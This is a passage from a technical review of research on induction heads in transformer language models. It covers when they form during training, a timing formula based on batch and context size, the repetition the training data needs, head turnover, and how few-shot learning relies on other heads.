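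She does not report one there, but she was not looking for it, so this is weak evidence that it was absent. A slight change of slope is easy to miss in a noisy curve that covers 400 billion tokens, and the transition may have come before step 300. Someone could examine the early part of the log on an expanded scale, and Biderman offered the intermediate checkpoints to anyone who asked. Without head scores or in-context learning scores, though, we can't tell whether GPT-NeoX-20B went through the same transition as the smaller models.

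### From 32 to 70 billion parameters

OPT-66B, part of Meta's open counterpart to GPT-3, is probably the largest model that researchers have systematically searched for induction heads. In *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022) scored all 4,608 of its attention heads for prefix matching and copying on random sequences. A small number of heads, in the upper half of its 64 layers, had high prefix-matching scores. A larger number could copy, and most of those were in still higher layers. A few heads did both, and Bansal and colleagues regard them as plausible induction heads.

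These heads also appear to matter for what the model can do. Bansal and colleagues ranked all heads by their importance for 14 language tasks, such as answering questions and completing everyday scenarios, and removed the least important first. Average accuracy barely changed until about 70% of the heads were gone. The model's total prefix-matching score stayed high while they removed the first 20% and fell steeply only after 40%, so heads that matter little for the tasks tend to do little prefix matching. However, the overlap was only partial, and they did not test the effect of removing only the induction heads.

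The study examined only the finished 66-billion-parameter model. It shows that the model has induction heads, but not whether they formed in a short early window or strengthened slowly over the whole run. The same limitation applies to smaller models that researchers have examined only at the end of training. For example, in a comment published with the paper by Olsson and colleagues, Tom Lieberum reported likely induction heads in GPT-2 XL and EleutherAI's GPT-Neo-2.7B.

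The location of the induction heads also differs. In the 2.7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models of Olsson and colleagues, most induction heads were in the first half of the layers, while those in OPT-66B are in the second half. The two families differ in architecture and training data as well as size, so this may be unrelated to scale. It is still a reason not to infer how one family developed during training from the fully trained models of another.

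Several fully open models of this size have public checkpoints, so the main limitation is how early those checkpoints start. Ai2's *OLMo 2 0325 32B* documents a 32-billion-parameter model trained on 6 trillion tokens, with public checkpoints and training logs. Each training step used about 8.4 million tokens. The earliest checkpoint found so far is mentioned in a user's question to the developers, *Clarification on `rope_theta` in the checkpoints*. It comes from step 1,000, which its label rounds to 9 billion tokens. By then the model had read more than one and a half times the window's upper limit.

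OLMo 3, the next generation, also has a 32-billion-parameter version. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* announced it along with intermediate checkpoints and training logs. Ai2 labels the checkpoints by step and uses step 10,000 as an example, but does not state which checkpoint is the earliest.

LLM360's *K2* describes a 65-billion-parameter model, about as large as OPT-66B, released with its training history. LLM360, an open research group, numbered the checkpoints of the main training stage up to 360, over about 1.3 trillion tokens. If they are evenly spaced, the first would come at about 3.6 billion tokens, inside the reported window, and the second at about 7.2 billion. That would be enough to check whether induction heads were already present by then, if the first few checkpoints were published. A newer model, LLM360's *K2-V2*, has 70 billion parameters, was pretrained on about 12 trillion tokens,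 and also comes with several checkpoints from each stage of training. Its model card does not identify the earliest checkpoint either.

The model cards for these large models contain benchmark results but no measurements of induction heads or in-context learning scores, though others may have made such measurements. Aoyama and Wilcox considered using BLOOM, a large multilingual model, but left it out because its available checkpoints probably all come after the transition. They concluded that Pythia was perhaps the only suitable model family, with open weights, a range of sizes and enough checkpoints early in training.

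Public loss logs are a partial substitute. Marin, an open project for training language models, published the loss curves of a 32-billion-parameter run and an account of the upward loss spikes that occurred later in training. The developers eventually fixed these by normalizing the queries and keys in the attention heads. Such spikes are a sign of unstable training and are unrelated to the induction bump. The account does not cover the first few billion tokens.

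The table sets out what each source establishes. A dash means that the studies described above did not measure the quantity in that model.

| Model | Parameters | Loss bump seen | Score jump seen | Induction heads seen forming | Earliest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 1 billion | – | – | Yes, between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens | Before training |
| OLMo 1B | 1 billion | – | – | Partly, with one already present at 2 billion tokens | 2 billion tokens |
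| OLMoE | 7 billion, 1 billion active | – | – | No, already present | 20 billion tokens |
| Full-scale series, 24 layers | 2.7 billion | Reported | Yes | Yes, but with at most one checkpoint in the window | 34 million tokens |
| Pythia 2.8B | 2.8 billion | – | – | Yes, within task circuits | Before training |
| Pythia 6.9B and 12B | 6.9 and 12 billion | – | – | – | Before training |
| Full-scale series, 40 layers | 13 billion | Reported | Yes | Yes, but with at most one checkpoint in the window | 34 million tokens |
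| GPT-NeoX-20B | 20 billion | None reported, log starts at 0.9 billion tokens | – | – | Not stated |
| OLMo 2 32B | 32 billion | – | – | – | 8.4 billion tokens, the earliest known |
| K2 | 65 billion | – | – | – | Not stated |
| OPT-66B | 66 billion | – | – | No, finished model only | None used |

Only the two entries from the original series show all three signs. Above one billion parameters, the only evidence for the jump in the use of context, which makes the transition important, comes from two training runs at one laboratory. There is independent evidence that the heads form in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. These studies include no direct observation of the transition in models with 13 to 66 billion parameters, although nothing in them suggests that it disappears.

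Whether the existing checkpoints could extend the record to 32 billion parameters depends on whether the timing of the transition is determined by the amount of text alone or also by the number of weight updates. If only the amount of text matters, the OLMo 2 checkpoint at step 1,000 comes too late. But the models of Olsson and colleagues needed roughly 2,400 to 4,800 updates to get through the reported window, so if updates also matter, the largest OLMo 2 model might still have been in the middle of the transition after 1,000 updates, or not yet have reached it.

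## What sets the timing, and why model size seems not to

Models trained with larger batches form induction heads after fewer updates but more tokens, so neither the number of updates nor the number of tokens sets the timing on its own. Aoyama and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula that predicts the timing before training starts.

### The formula and its fit

Most of their models were two-layer GPT-2-style transformers with 50 million parameters, trained on a billion tokens of web text. They varied the batch size from 4 to 512 sequences with the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, and the context length from 4 to 2,048 tokens with the batch fixed at 16 sequences. They also trained models with 125 million and 350 million parameters at seven settings each, and added six Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction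 heads, which left 35 models for the analysis.

For each model, they followed the highest prefix-matching score of any head and fitted three connected straight lines to it, for the flat start, the steep rise and the plateau. The emergence point is where the first two lines meet, so it marks the beginning of the rise. The number of updates *U* and tokens *N* at that point are approximately

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{B^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}, \qquad N = UBC = e^{13.26}\,B^{0.63}\,C^{0.38}$$

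where *B* is the number of sequences per batch and *C* the number of tokens per context. Doubling the batch cuts the number of updates by 23% but raises the number of tokens by 55%. Doubling the context cuts the updates by 35% and raises the tokens by 30%.

The predicted and observed numbers of tokens have a correlation of .986. This makes the formula look more accurate than it is, because the number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by *B* and *C*, which vary widely between the runs. Predicting the number of updates for models left out of the fit is a harder test. In five such tests, the formula explained 77% to 93% of the variation, which is still good for two variables.

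Aoyama and colleagues trained the small model with three random seeds at six of the settings. The table compares the average emergence points with the formula.

| Sequences per batch | Tokens per context | Updates observed | Updates predicted | Tokens observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 64 | 20,300 | 15,600 | 21 million |
| 16 | 256 | 6,700 | 6,600 | 28 million |
| 16 | 1,024 | 3,200 | 2,800 | 53 million |
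| 16 | 2,048 | 2,900 | 1,800 | 94 million |
| 128 | 1,024 | 970 | 1,300 | 127 million |
| 512 | 1,024 | 810 | 780 | 426 million |

The formula captures the overall trend, but the savings shrink at larger batch sizes. Under the formula, going from 128 to 512 sequences should cut the number of updates by 40%, but it cut them by only about 16%. (Both figures are rough, since these models' checkpoints were 100 million tokens apart by then.) Aoyama and colleagues connect this to the idea of a critical batch size. Averaging over more sequences makes each update more accurate, but beyond some point the improvement is small. The number of updates needed would then stop falling, and the number of tokens needed would grow in direct proportion to the batch size.

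### How far the result about model size goes

Aoyama and colleagues found no effect of model size when they added it to the formula. Its exponent was −0.003, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.130 to 0.125. But they could have missed a moderate effect, because the largest model has about 140 times as many parameters as the smallest, and over that range an exponent at either end of the interval would change the timing by a factor of almost two.

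The ranges are also narrower than the paper states. It describes 50 million to 7 billion parameters as more than three orders of magnitude, but that is a little over two, and the tokens per update span about 3.6 orders of magnitude rather than five. More seriously, all the models above 350 million parameters come from Pythia and used batches of 1,024 sequences and contexts of 2,048 tokens. The study therefore can't show whether batch size and context length have the same effect in a model with billions of parameters as in a small one.

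*Pythia* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2023) describes training the whole family of models twice. Three of the models, the largest with 1.4 billion parameters, used 4 million tokens per update the first time and 2 million the second. Comparing the two versions would show the effect of batch size in a billion-parameter model, but only the second version has checkpoints from before update 1,000.

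Even the second version has no saved checkpoints between updates 512 and 1,000, so two models could differ in timing by a factor of nearly two and still seem to change together. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found that induction heads appear at around update 1,000 in all seven Pythia models they examined, but the same gap limits this finding.

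More frequent checkpoints do show an effect of size among the smallest models. Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, retrained the four smallest Pythia models and saved them often during the transition. For each model, they chose to analyze a period that ended once an induction head had reached a score of about 0.4 to 0.5. That period ended at about update 2,000 for the model with 14 million parameters, 1,200 for 31 million, 1,000 for 70 million and 800 for 160 million. It ended earlier in larger models, by about 800 updates for the first increase in size but only about 200 for each of the next two.

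Model size may have an effect that levels off in larger models. Tigges and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about several kinds of attention heads in Pythia, which seem to have a maximum speed of formation, even in larger models. This is plausible for induction heads because the circuit needs only two heads, and copying is equally useful for predicting the text at every model size. Developers also usually train larger models with lower learning rates, which could cancel some of their advantage. The formula has no term for the learning rate because Aoyama and colleagues used the same peak value for every model they trained.

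### Three training runs

The predictions in this table were calculated from the formula; Aoyama and colleagues do not report them. The batch size for the models of Olsson and colleagues is the roughly 1.05 million tokens used per update divided by the models' context length.

| Training run | Sequences per batch | Tokens per context | Predicted updates | Predicted tokens | Reported timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
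| Pythia | 1,024 | 2,048 | 390 | 0.8 billion | First strong heads between 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens in Pythia 1B |
| Olsson and colleagues | 128 | 8,192 | 360 | 0.4 billion | 1 to 3 billion for small models, 2.5 to 5 billion in the general account |
| Hypothetical large run | 2,048 | 8,192 | 130 | 2.1 billion | – |

The formula's prediction for Pythia is reasonable. It gives the start of the rise, so strong heads should appear somewhat later, as they do in Pythia 1B. But the formula was based partly on six Pythia models, so this is not an independent test.

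The second prediction is far too early. It is about a third of the token count at which the small models' window begins, and less than a sixth of the count at which the general window begins. For the small models, the earlier window of 1 to 3 billion tokens fits the evidence better than the later one of 2.5 to 5 billion. Olsson and colleagues reduced these models' weight decay, a setting that pulls weights toward zero, at about 5 billion tokens, which they say was well after the transition. They also say that the transition overlapped with the learning-rate warm-up, which covered the first 1.5 billion tokens. Both statements are consistent with the earlier window and inconsistent with the later one. The later window may come from the full-scale series, whose checkpoints were too sparse to locate its limits precisely.

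That leaves a gap between 0.4 and at least 1 billion tokens. A small part of it arises because the formula dates the first rise in prefix matching rather than the jump in the use of context. Aoyama and colleagues also fitted the formula to the point at which models start to complete repeated patterns correctly, and that version still gives only 0.5 billion tokens for this setting.

Context length could explain more. A longer context gives each update more text and contains more repetition, but it also makes the right earlier token harder to find. Aoyama and colleagues suspect that this difficulty eventually outweighs the benefits, because some of their runs with very long contexts seemed to form heads later again. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* also derives a waiting time that grows with context length, though for an artificial task. If contexts beyond 2,048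 tokens saved no further updates, the prediction for Olsson and colleagues' models would rise to about 840 updates, or 0.9 billion tokens.

GPT-2's architecture also differs. Unlike the models of Olsson and colleagues, it adds information about position to the residual stream, which gives it a second way to build an induction head. The smeared-key experiment showed that a small change to the architecture can move the transition, but no comparison isolates the effect of this difference.

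### The overlap with warm-up

Warm-up is another likely cause of the delay. If the learning rate rose linearly over the first 1.5 billion tokens, it would have reached only a quarter of its peak at 0.4 billion. If the growth of the heads also depends on the sum of the learning rates over all updates so far, matching the total from 360 updates at the peak rate would take about 1,010 updates, or 1.1 billion tokens, which is just inside the small models' window. The correction hardly matters for the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, because their warm-up took only 1% of a much shorter run.

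The same reasoning works less well for Pythia. A warm-up of 1,430 updates, or 1% of a Pythia run, would move the predicted start from update 390 to about 1,060, but Pythia 1B already had strong induction heads at update 1,000. A low learning rate probably delays the transition by less than this simple calculation implies.

Some evidence also suggests that warm-up matters little. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) compares two runs with warm-ups of 1,430 and 715 updates, using a tool that tracks features inside the model across checkpoints. The features developed at the same checkpoints in both runs, although the run with the shorter warm-up had a much lower loss at the point of fastest change. The comparison covers features in general rather than induction heads, and widely spaced checkpoints could hide a modest shift in timing. A direct test would train the same model with different warm-ups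 and compare when its prefix-matching scores rise.

Warm-up may therefore delay the transition, but it is unlikely to cause the jump, which the one-layer models never showed despite the same warm-up.

### What to expect in a very large run

In the hypothetical large run, the transition would begin after about 130 updates. If the whole run covered 15 trillion tokens, that would be 0.014% of the way through.

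This prediction goes well beyond the data. The run uses eight times as many tokens per update as any model in the fit, and its context is four times as long. The version of the formula for correct completions predicts that the model would start completing patterns after about 100 updates, before its heads had begun to match them. But in the models that Aoyama and colleagues trained, correct completions always came later than matching.

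The transition could well begin later. If the number of updates before the transition stops falling at about 800, as the runs with the largest batches suggest, it would begin at about 13 billion tokens. A warm-up of 2,000 updates could also delay the start, from update 130 to about update 720 (12 billion tokens) by the sum-of-learning-rates argument. In either case, the transition would begin within the first 0.1% of the run, during the warm-up and before a first checkpoint at update 1,000. If both effects applied in full, it would begin at about update 1,800, but the Pythia result makes such a long delay unlikely.

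A transition this early would be easy to miss. The loss is falling steeply anyway, the learning rate is changing, and the first saved model may already contain induction heads. A published loss curve without a visible bump is therefore poor evidence that a large model skipped the transition.

The earliest known checkpoint of OLMo 2 32B is from update 1,000. If each update used 2,048 sequences of 4,096 tokens, the formula puts the start of the transition at about update 200, or 1.7 billion tokens, and the checkpoint would be much too late to capture it. If the transition actually starts closer to update 800, the induction heads might still be getting stronger at update 1,000, so the checkpoint is worth measuring.

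### How much repetition the text needs

Batch and context size affect when the heads form, but they form only if copying helps predict the training text. Aoyama and colleagues first tested this by selecting text to vary the share of training sequences that contained a repeated pair of tokens. More repetition made the scores rise faster and end higher but had no significant effect on when the rise began. This suggests that context length matters in the formula mainly because it changes the amount of text per update, although longer contexts also contain more repeated pairs.

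They then separated two properties of repetition. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the same context. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. If "Mrs" appears often but a different name follows each time, frequency is high and reliability is low.

To control both properties, they generated text from the word-pair statistics of real web pages and trained 60 small models on different combinations. Induction heads formed only when the two were high enough together. The boundary is approximately

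$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}$$

If half the tokens are repeats, about 20% of those repeats need to be followed by the same token as before. If only a tenth are repeats, the requirement rises to 37%. This reliability matters more than how often tokens repeat, because a head that often copies the wrong token does not lower the loss.

Models formed induction heads on almost any text with enough repetition. In a further experiment on artificial languages, the overall distribution of tokens and the presence of word-like categories mattered only near the boundary between enough repetition and too little. Near that boundary, induction heads formed only if the language had both word-like categories and a realistic mix of common and rare words.

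The boundary does not carry over exactly to real text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, with contexts of 64 tokens, 17% of tokens were repeats, and only 7% of those were followed by the same token as before. This is far below the boundary, yet models trained on this text formed induction heads, probably because real repetition is uneven. In the generated text, every repeated token had the same chance of being followed by the same token as before. In real text, a name or a piece of formatting may repeat very reliably while most common words do not, and a head can learn from the reliable cases.

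The threshold is probably irrelevant in practice for large models. With 1,024-token contexts and the GPT-2 tokenizer, reliability is about 29% in FineWeb and 30% in Dolma, two large collections of training text, and 54% in the Pile, Pythia's training set. The threshold for all three is 20% or less. Longer contexts raise both frequency and reliability, so modern training runs, which use longer contexts, should be even further above it. A lack of repetition is therefore not a good reason to expect the transition to disappear in larger models.

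### Changing the text near the transition

Chen and colleagues studied which real training text causes induction heads to form. They used influence functions, which estimate how a model would change if one training sample counted slightly more. Here, the change they estimated was in how strongly a particular induction head promotes the correct token in repeated random sequences. They then checked the estimates by changing the training text and retraining the models.

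Removing the most influential samples, at most 10% of those in the period analyzed, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Adding extra copies of these samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or adding the same number of random samples had little effect. The scores eventually reached similar levels either way, so the influential samples mainly affect how fast the heads form.

Many of the most influential samples look like junk to a human reader. They include XML files with long encoded strings, LaTeX, database rows and a few characters repeated over and over. But simple repetition does not fully explain their effect. When Chen and colleagues added control samples containing the same repeated pairs and triples of tokens, the heads improved less than they did with the selected samples.

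The influential samples were spread evenly over the period rather than concentrated just before the transition. Chen and colleagues tested whether the samples' timing mattered in the 14-million-parameter model, whose scores rose most steeply between about updates 1,200 and 2,000. They replaced influential samples from updates 1,400 to 1,500 with others from earlier or later in training. Influential samples from any of these periods worked better than random ones. In another run, they ignored 95% of the samples in the window, and the scores still rose noticeably.

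These results rule out a special batch of text as the trigger. Chen and colleagues conclude that the signal builds up steadily and that the transition happens once the model has seen enough tokens. The steady buildup is well supported and fits the S-curve account, in which a circuit can grow for some time before it has much effect. The token threshold is less convincing. With 95% of the samples ignored, each update used only about 51 sequences instead of 1,024. If progress depended only on the number of tokens, it should have nearly stopped. The result makes more sense if many small-batch updates can achieve much of what large-batch updates do, as the formula also implies.

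The model's response to repetition changes during the transition. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, also retrained the 14-million-parameter Pythia model, saving it every 100 updates. They measured how closely the losses on different repeated sequences rise and fall together when the weights change slightly. These losses became more closely linked just after scores began to rise for the heads that would become induction heads. A weight change that lowers the loss on one repeated sequence then tends to lower it on others, even if they contain different tokens.

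The experiments by Chen and colleagues also support the claim that induction heads help models use context. When they changed the training text so that the heads formed earlier or later, a slightly different version of the in-context learning score moved with them. This is better evidence of causation than the two merely appearing together, although repetitive text might also improve the use of context in other ways.

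All of the retrained models had at most 160 million parameters. Artificial samples based on patterns from the smallest model raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%, so similar text seems to help across these sizes. Chen and colleagues estimated the influence of training samples on OLMo 2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, but did not retrain these models. The most influential samples still contained a lot of repetition, but it was often looser, such as lists of months with changing numbers or the same phrase with one word altered.

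## What forms during the transition in larger models, and what comes later

Large and small models go through the transition at roughly the same point and with the same rise in the in-context learning score. This doesn't establish that the same thing happens inside them, because the score and the loss curve measure only how well a model predicts. The 13-billion-parameter model in the original series has 1,600 attention heads and the small two-layer models have 24, so the large model could reach the same score with a different mix of heads. It could also change the mix later without changing the score.

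### Other heads in the same window

Olsson and colleagues take this possibility most seriously for large models. An induction head is one kind of composition head, a head that uses the output of a head in an earlier layer to determine where to attend. Small models may have room only for the most useful kind of composition head. Above some model size, other composition heads that form in the same window could together contribute more to the jump than induction heads.

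Olsson and colleagues counter that their measurements look similar at every model size, and they question how the mechanism could change without the measurements showing it. But most of those measurements would look the same whichever heads produced the improvement, and the prefix-matching scores show only that induction heads are present.

In Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, Tigges and colleagues found that successor heads, which continue sequences such as the days of the week, emerged at about the same time as induction heads. Two other kinds of head appeared then or shortly afterwards: name-mover heads, which copy a name that earlier heads have helped to select, and copy-suppression heads, which make a word less likely when the model is about to repeat it.

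The timing is less uniform in other models. According to *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, OLMo 1B had three strong induction heads by 23 billion tokens but did not have 30 clear previous-token heads until 117 billion. Pythia 1B had both groups by the same checkpoint.

None of these studies measured how much the other heads add to the in-context learning score. Name-mover and successor heads help with fairly specific kinds of text, so they probably add much less than general copying does. Other heads could still contribute more than these examples suggest, mainly because a large model may contain many more kinds of composition head than anyone has catalogued.

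Induction heads may also do more in a large model. Of the three heads that Olsson and colleagues describe from their 13-billion-parameter model, one mostly copies text literally and another helps with translation. As the model works through a sentence in one language, the translation head attends to the next word to be translated in an earlier version in another language, moving back or forward where the word order differs.

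They tested the third head on made-up lines that each followed one of four patterns, such as a month and then an animal, and ended in a number that identified the pattern. When the model had to predict the number, the head put about 65% of its attention on the right earlier positions, compared with about 25% if it had ignored the patterns. For "January bird", it attended mainly to "April fish" rather than "grey bird", which shares a word but follows a different pattern.

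All three heads had prefix-matching scores of at least 0.75 on random tokens, so the score cannot distinguish a head that only copies from one that also matches by meaning. The examples were hand-picked, so they don't show how common such heads are.

### Why the score stays at 0.4 nats

The in-context learning score stays near 0.4 nats as models grow and as training continues, which is puzzling because the models' predictions keep improving.

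Part of the answer is that the score is the difference between two losses, so an improvement that lowers both equally leaves it unchanged. Suppose one model has a loss of 3.0 nats at the 50th token and 2.6 at the 500th, and a better model has losses of 2.4 and 2.0. Both score 0.4, although the better model typically gives the right token about 1.8 times the probability.

Something close to this happens as models grow, because large models gain most of their advantage within the first ten tokens. Olsson and colleagues suggest that large models contain more information about the world and so need less from the context. Around the 100th token, small models even improve slightly faster, apparently because they are still extracting information that large models extracted earlier. This explains why the score doesn't grow with size, but not why the remaining gain is so nearly equal, which Olsson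 and colleagues still find strange.

The score can also stay flat while the contributions of different heads change. If induction heads supplied 0.35 of the 0.4 nats just after the transition but only 0.15 at the end of training, and other heads made up the difference, the score would stay the same. Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that their case for induction heads is therefore stronger at the transition than at the end of training. Their ablations rule out such a shift only in small attention-only models.

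### Heads that drop out and heads that join

Individual induction heads change after the transition. Xu took the first checkpoint where any heads passed his threshold and compared those heads with the ones that passed it in the finished model. The Jaccard index of the two sets (the number of heads in both divided by the number in either) was 0.33 for Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B and 0.29 for OLMoE. It stayed between 0.2 and 0.5 when he made the threshold looser or stricter.

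In Pythia 1B, these figures mean that two of the five early heads remained, three dropped out, and one joined later. In OLMoE, the two strongest early heads attended to the induction target 165 and 156 times as much as to an average position, but by the end of training those ratios had fallen to 3 and 1. In OLMo 1B, by contrast, no heads dropped out, and the overlap is low only because the model started with one head and gained two.

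The first set in Pythia 1B was taken after 6.3 billion tokens of training and the first set in OLMoE after 20 billion. Induction heads had probably existed for a while by then, so the overlap with the heads that formed during the transition could be even lower.

A head that no longer shows the induction pattern may still be needed for induction. To test this, Xu switched off groups of heads and measured the change in how often the model correctly completed a repeated pair of random tokens. For the finished models, he compared the results with those from switching off randomly chosen heads in the same layers. The table gives the changes in percentage points.

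| Heads switched off | What they had become by the end | Change at the early checkpoint | Change at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B, the three that dropped out | Attention sinks | −10.2 | +0.3 |
| Pythia 1B, final induction heads | Induction heads | – | −3.8 |
| OLMoE, all that dropped out | Mixed | −10.3 | −4.0 |
| OLMoE, one that dropped out | Duplicate-token head | – | −3.1 |
| OLMoE, another that dropped out | Attention sink | – | −0.3 |
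| OLMoE, those that joined late | Induction heads | −1.7 | −4.3 |

An attention sink is a head that puts most of its attention on the first token, whatever the text. Heads that became sinks no longer mattered for the task. One head became a duplicate-token head, which attends to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and it was still needed. Another OLMoE head had been a duplicate-token head throughout and never showed the induction pattern, but switching it off reduced performance by 3.2 points, compared with about 0.5 for random heads.

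Xu concludes that finding the earlier occurrence is one step of induction, and that screening for the induction pattern misses the heads that perform this step. The textbook circuit has no such step because its previous-token head makes it unnecessary. The second mechanism that Olsson and colleagues saw signs of in GPT-2 begins with this step, but it relies on position information that GPT-2 adds to the residual stream and OLMoE does not. The ablations show that duplicate-token heads matter in OLMoE, but not how.

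The effects of switching off the heads are also hard to compare across training. The finished models completed only about 4 to 5% of the patterns, so a drop of 3 or 4 points is most of the accuracy they had. At the early checkpoints, switching off the heads lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, so the models must have been better at this test earlier in training. As training continues, a test with a single repeated pair among random tokens may become less representative of what induction heads do.

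### The same algorithm with different heads

Tigges and colleagues saw similar changes in the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. One name-mover head took on its role after about 4 billion tokens of training and suddenly lost it at about 30 billion. The main successor head weakened near the end of training, just as another grew stronger. The model's performance on the tasks did not fall. It may have switched to a different method, or it may have used the same method with different heads.

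They tested this on the indirect-object task, in which John gives a drink to someone and the right answer is "Mary". The fully trained model solves it in three steps. First, induction heads or duplicate-token heads detect that "John" appears twice. Then S-inhibition heads use this information to steer later heads away from "John". Finally, name-mover heads copy "Mary" and copy-suppression heads make "John" less likely.

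For each step, the researchers disrupted the heads expected to perform it and divided the effect by the effect of disrupting every head that could perform it. A result near 100% means that the expected heads perform almost all of the step. The results were generally above 50%, and above 70% for the last step. In models with 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, they changed little once the circuit had formed.

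This is good evidence that a circuit can survive the replacement of its parts, but it comes from a single task with a well-known solution. Tigges and colleagues also began each comparison only after all the expected types of head were present, so their results do not cover the transition itself. The circuits differed slightly between model sizes, as all but the smallest model's used duplicate-token heads.

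Model size may also reduce turnover. Tigges and colleagues compared the full set of heads and MLPs in each circuit from one checkpoint to the next and found that the sets were more stable in larger models. Their circuits contain many more components than Xu's sets of three to six heads, so the two results don't conflict. But the low overlap in billion-parameter models may not hold in much larger ones.

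### From copying tokens to copying words

Some heads copy whole words instead of single tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (Feucht, Todd et al., 2025) calls these concept induction heads and studies them in four models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, including OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B. A tokenizer may split "windowpane" into "window", "p" and "ane". When the model is about to repeat the word, an ordinary induction head attends to "window", the next token. A concept induction head attends to "ane", the last token, because models tend to store a word's meaning there.

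To find such heads, they gave a model some random tokens, then a word made up of several tokens, then the same random tokens again. They also ran a version with different tokens in the first half of the prompt, so that there was nothing to copy. They then took one head's output from the first run, at the position just before the word should reappear, and inserted it into the second run. If this made the word's second token more likely one step later, the head was probably copying the whole word. To find ordinary induction heads, they used random tokens in place of the word and measured the effect on the next token.

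Few heads ranked near the top on both measures. Removing the top concept heads made Llama-2-7B worse at translating words and finding synonyms and antonyms, but it could still copy nonsense. It lost that ability when the top ordinary induction heads were removed instead, though it could still translate. With 32 ordinary induction heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence it was asked to copy exactly. Removing ordinary induction heads gave less clear results in Pythia-6.9B.

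Feucht and colleagues also followed the highest-scoring heads across training checkpoints. In OLMo-2-7B, some of the top concept heads had been good at copying single tokens before they became concept heads. This trend was less clear in Pythia-6.9B. The evidence is suggestive at best, because they plotted only four heads of each kind per model. Such a shift would explain why a head might lose the literal induction pattern but remain useful.

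It also suggests a weakness in the turnover result. Xu used random tokens both to classify heads and to test whether they mattered. A head that had switched to copying words would have little to copy in such text, and might attend to the first token instead. It would then look like an attention sink, and removing it would have no effect. Some heads that seem to have become inactive could therefore still be functioning in ordinary text.

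### Few-shot learning needs more than copying

In few-shot learning, a model sees several examples of a task and has to perform the task on a new case. This is narrower than what the in-context learning score measures. Some attention heads, called function-vector heads, output a representation of the task, and inserting this output into an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task there.

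In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt found that few-shot performance depends mainly on function-vector heads and much less on induction heads, especially in larger models. They also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads during training. These findings are compatible with those of Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much loss drops between early and late tokens in the context. Induction heads could account for most of that 0.4-nat drop and still matter little for few-shot accuracy.

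Function-vector heads and concept heads also do different jobs, as Feucht and colleagues showed with translation prompts in Llama-2-7B. When they inserted the outputs of function-vector heads from a French-to-English prompt into a German-to-Russian one, the model translated the German word into English. Inserting outputs from concept heads changed the word but not the output language. The division is incomplete, since the top concept head in each of the two Llama models was also its top function-vector head.

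*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) explains in more detail how models do one few-shot task. The model reads a list of short sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after each pleasant sentence and "bar" after each complaint, and has to label a new sentence. Literal induction can't supply the label because the new sentence hasn't occurred before.

In Qwen3-4B, heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at the position of that sentence's label. About 90 "reader" heads in the upper layers then attend to labels whose class matches the new sentence and copy them. A reader is in effect an induction head that matches on class. Removing 20 readers cut the correct label's advantage over the other label by 0.74 nats, while removing 20 random heads changed it by 0.02 nats.

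Ordinary induction heads can even weaken a model's preference for the correct label. When Gao and Gao removed the 16 heads in Llama-3.2-3B that scored highest on a standard induction test, the correct label's advantage grew by about one nat. Those heads had been keeping the reader heads' attention on the first token.

They then examined when these abilities appear relative to one another in OLMo-2 models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. Each prompt had four labeled examples. Some prompts used two labels twice each, while others used four different labels so the model could not rely on repetition.

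| Ability | OLMo-2 1B | OLMo-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Copies a label that has occurred twice | At the first checkpoint, 21 billion tokens | At the first checkpoint, 42 billion tokens |
| Usually gives no label when none has repeated | Between 315 and 839 billion tokens | At the first checkpoint |
| Favors the label of the matching class when none has repeated | Never | By 630 billion tokens |

The first checkpoints come much too late to show when copying starts, but they suggest that models learn to copy a label before they learn to choose the right one. After 21 billion training tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model already gave a repeated label as its top prediction, but the correct label was only about 12% more likely than the other.

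Retrieval by class appeared much later, by 630 billion tokens in the 7-billion-parameter model, whereas Pythia 1B had formed strong induction heads within its first few billion. At 630 billion tokens, the correct label was typically about 2.4 times as likely as the alternative. Accuracy was 67% on only 30 prompts, and guessing between two labels would do at least as well about one time in twenty. The positive result at 3.9 trillion tokens makes a fluke less likely, but five checkpoints are too few to show whether the ability arrived suddenly.

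The smaller model's failure shows that copying alone is not enough for this task. Pythia 1.4B also performed at chance at all six checkpoints that Gao and Gao tested, although Pythia models of similar size form induction heads very early. Size may not be the whole explanation, because Qwen3-0.6B has working readers, at least on an easier test with twelve examples and repeated labels.

### What persists

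The phase change persists in the sense that, early in training, models with up to 13 billion parameters acquire a general ability to copy, and there is no evidence that they later lose it. The algorithm probably persists too, although the direct evidence covers models only up to 2.8 billion parameters and comes from a task in which induction is only one step. The individual heads often do not keep their original roles. Some stop contributing, at least on random text, and others move to a different part of the circuit or begin to copy larger units.

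Models with 7 or 8 billion parameters still need induction heads to copy unfamiliar text exactly, but they rely mostly on other heads for few-shot learning. A loss bump and a jump to 0.4 nats in a large model are therefore good evidence that it has learned to copy, but much weaker evidence about how it will use its context by the end of training. Some of its later ability to use context may develop from the early induction heads, as the histories of concept heads and function-vector heads suggest. Retrieval by class could be one of the later stages that the first reading predicts, but only if closely spaced checkpoints show that it appears abruptly.

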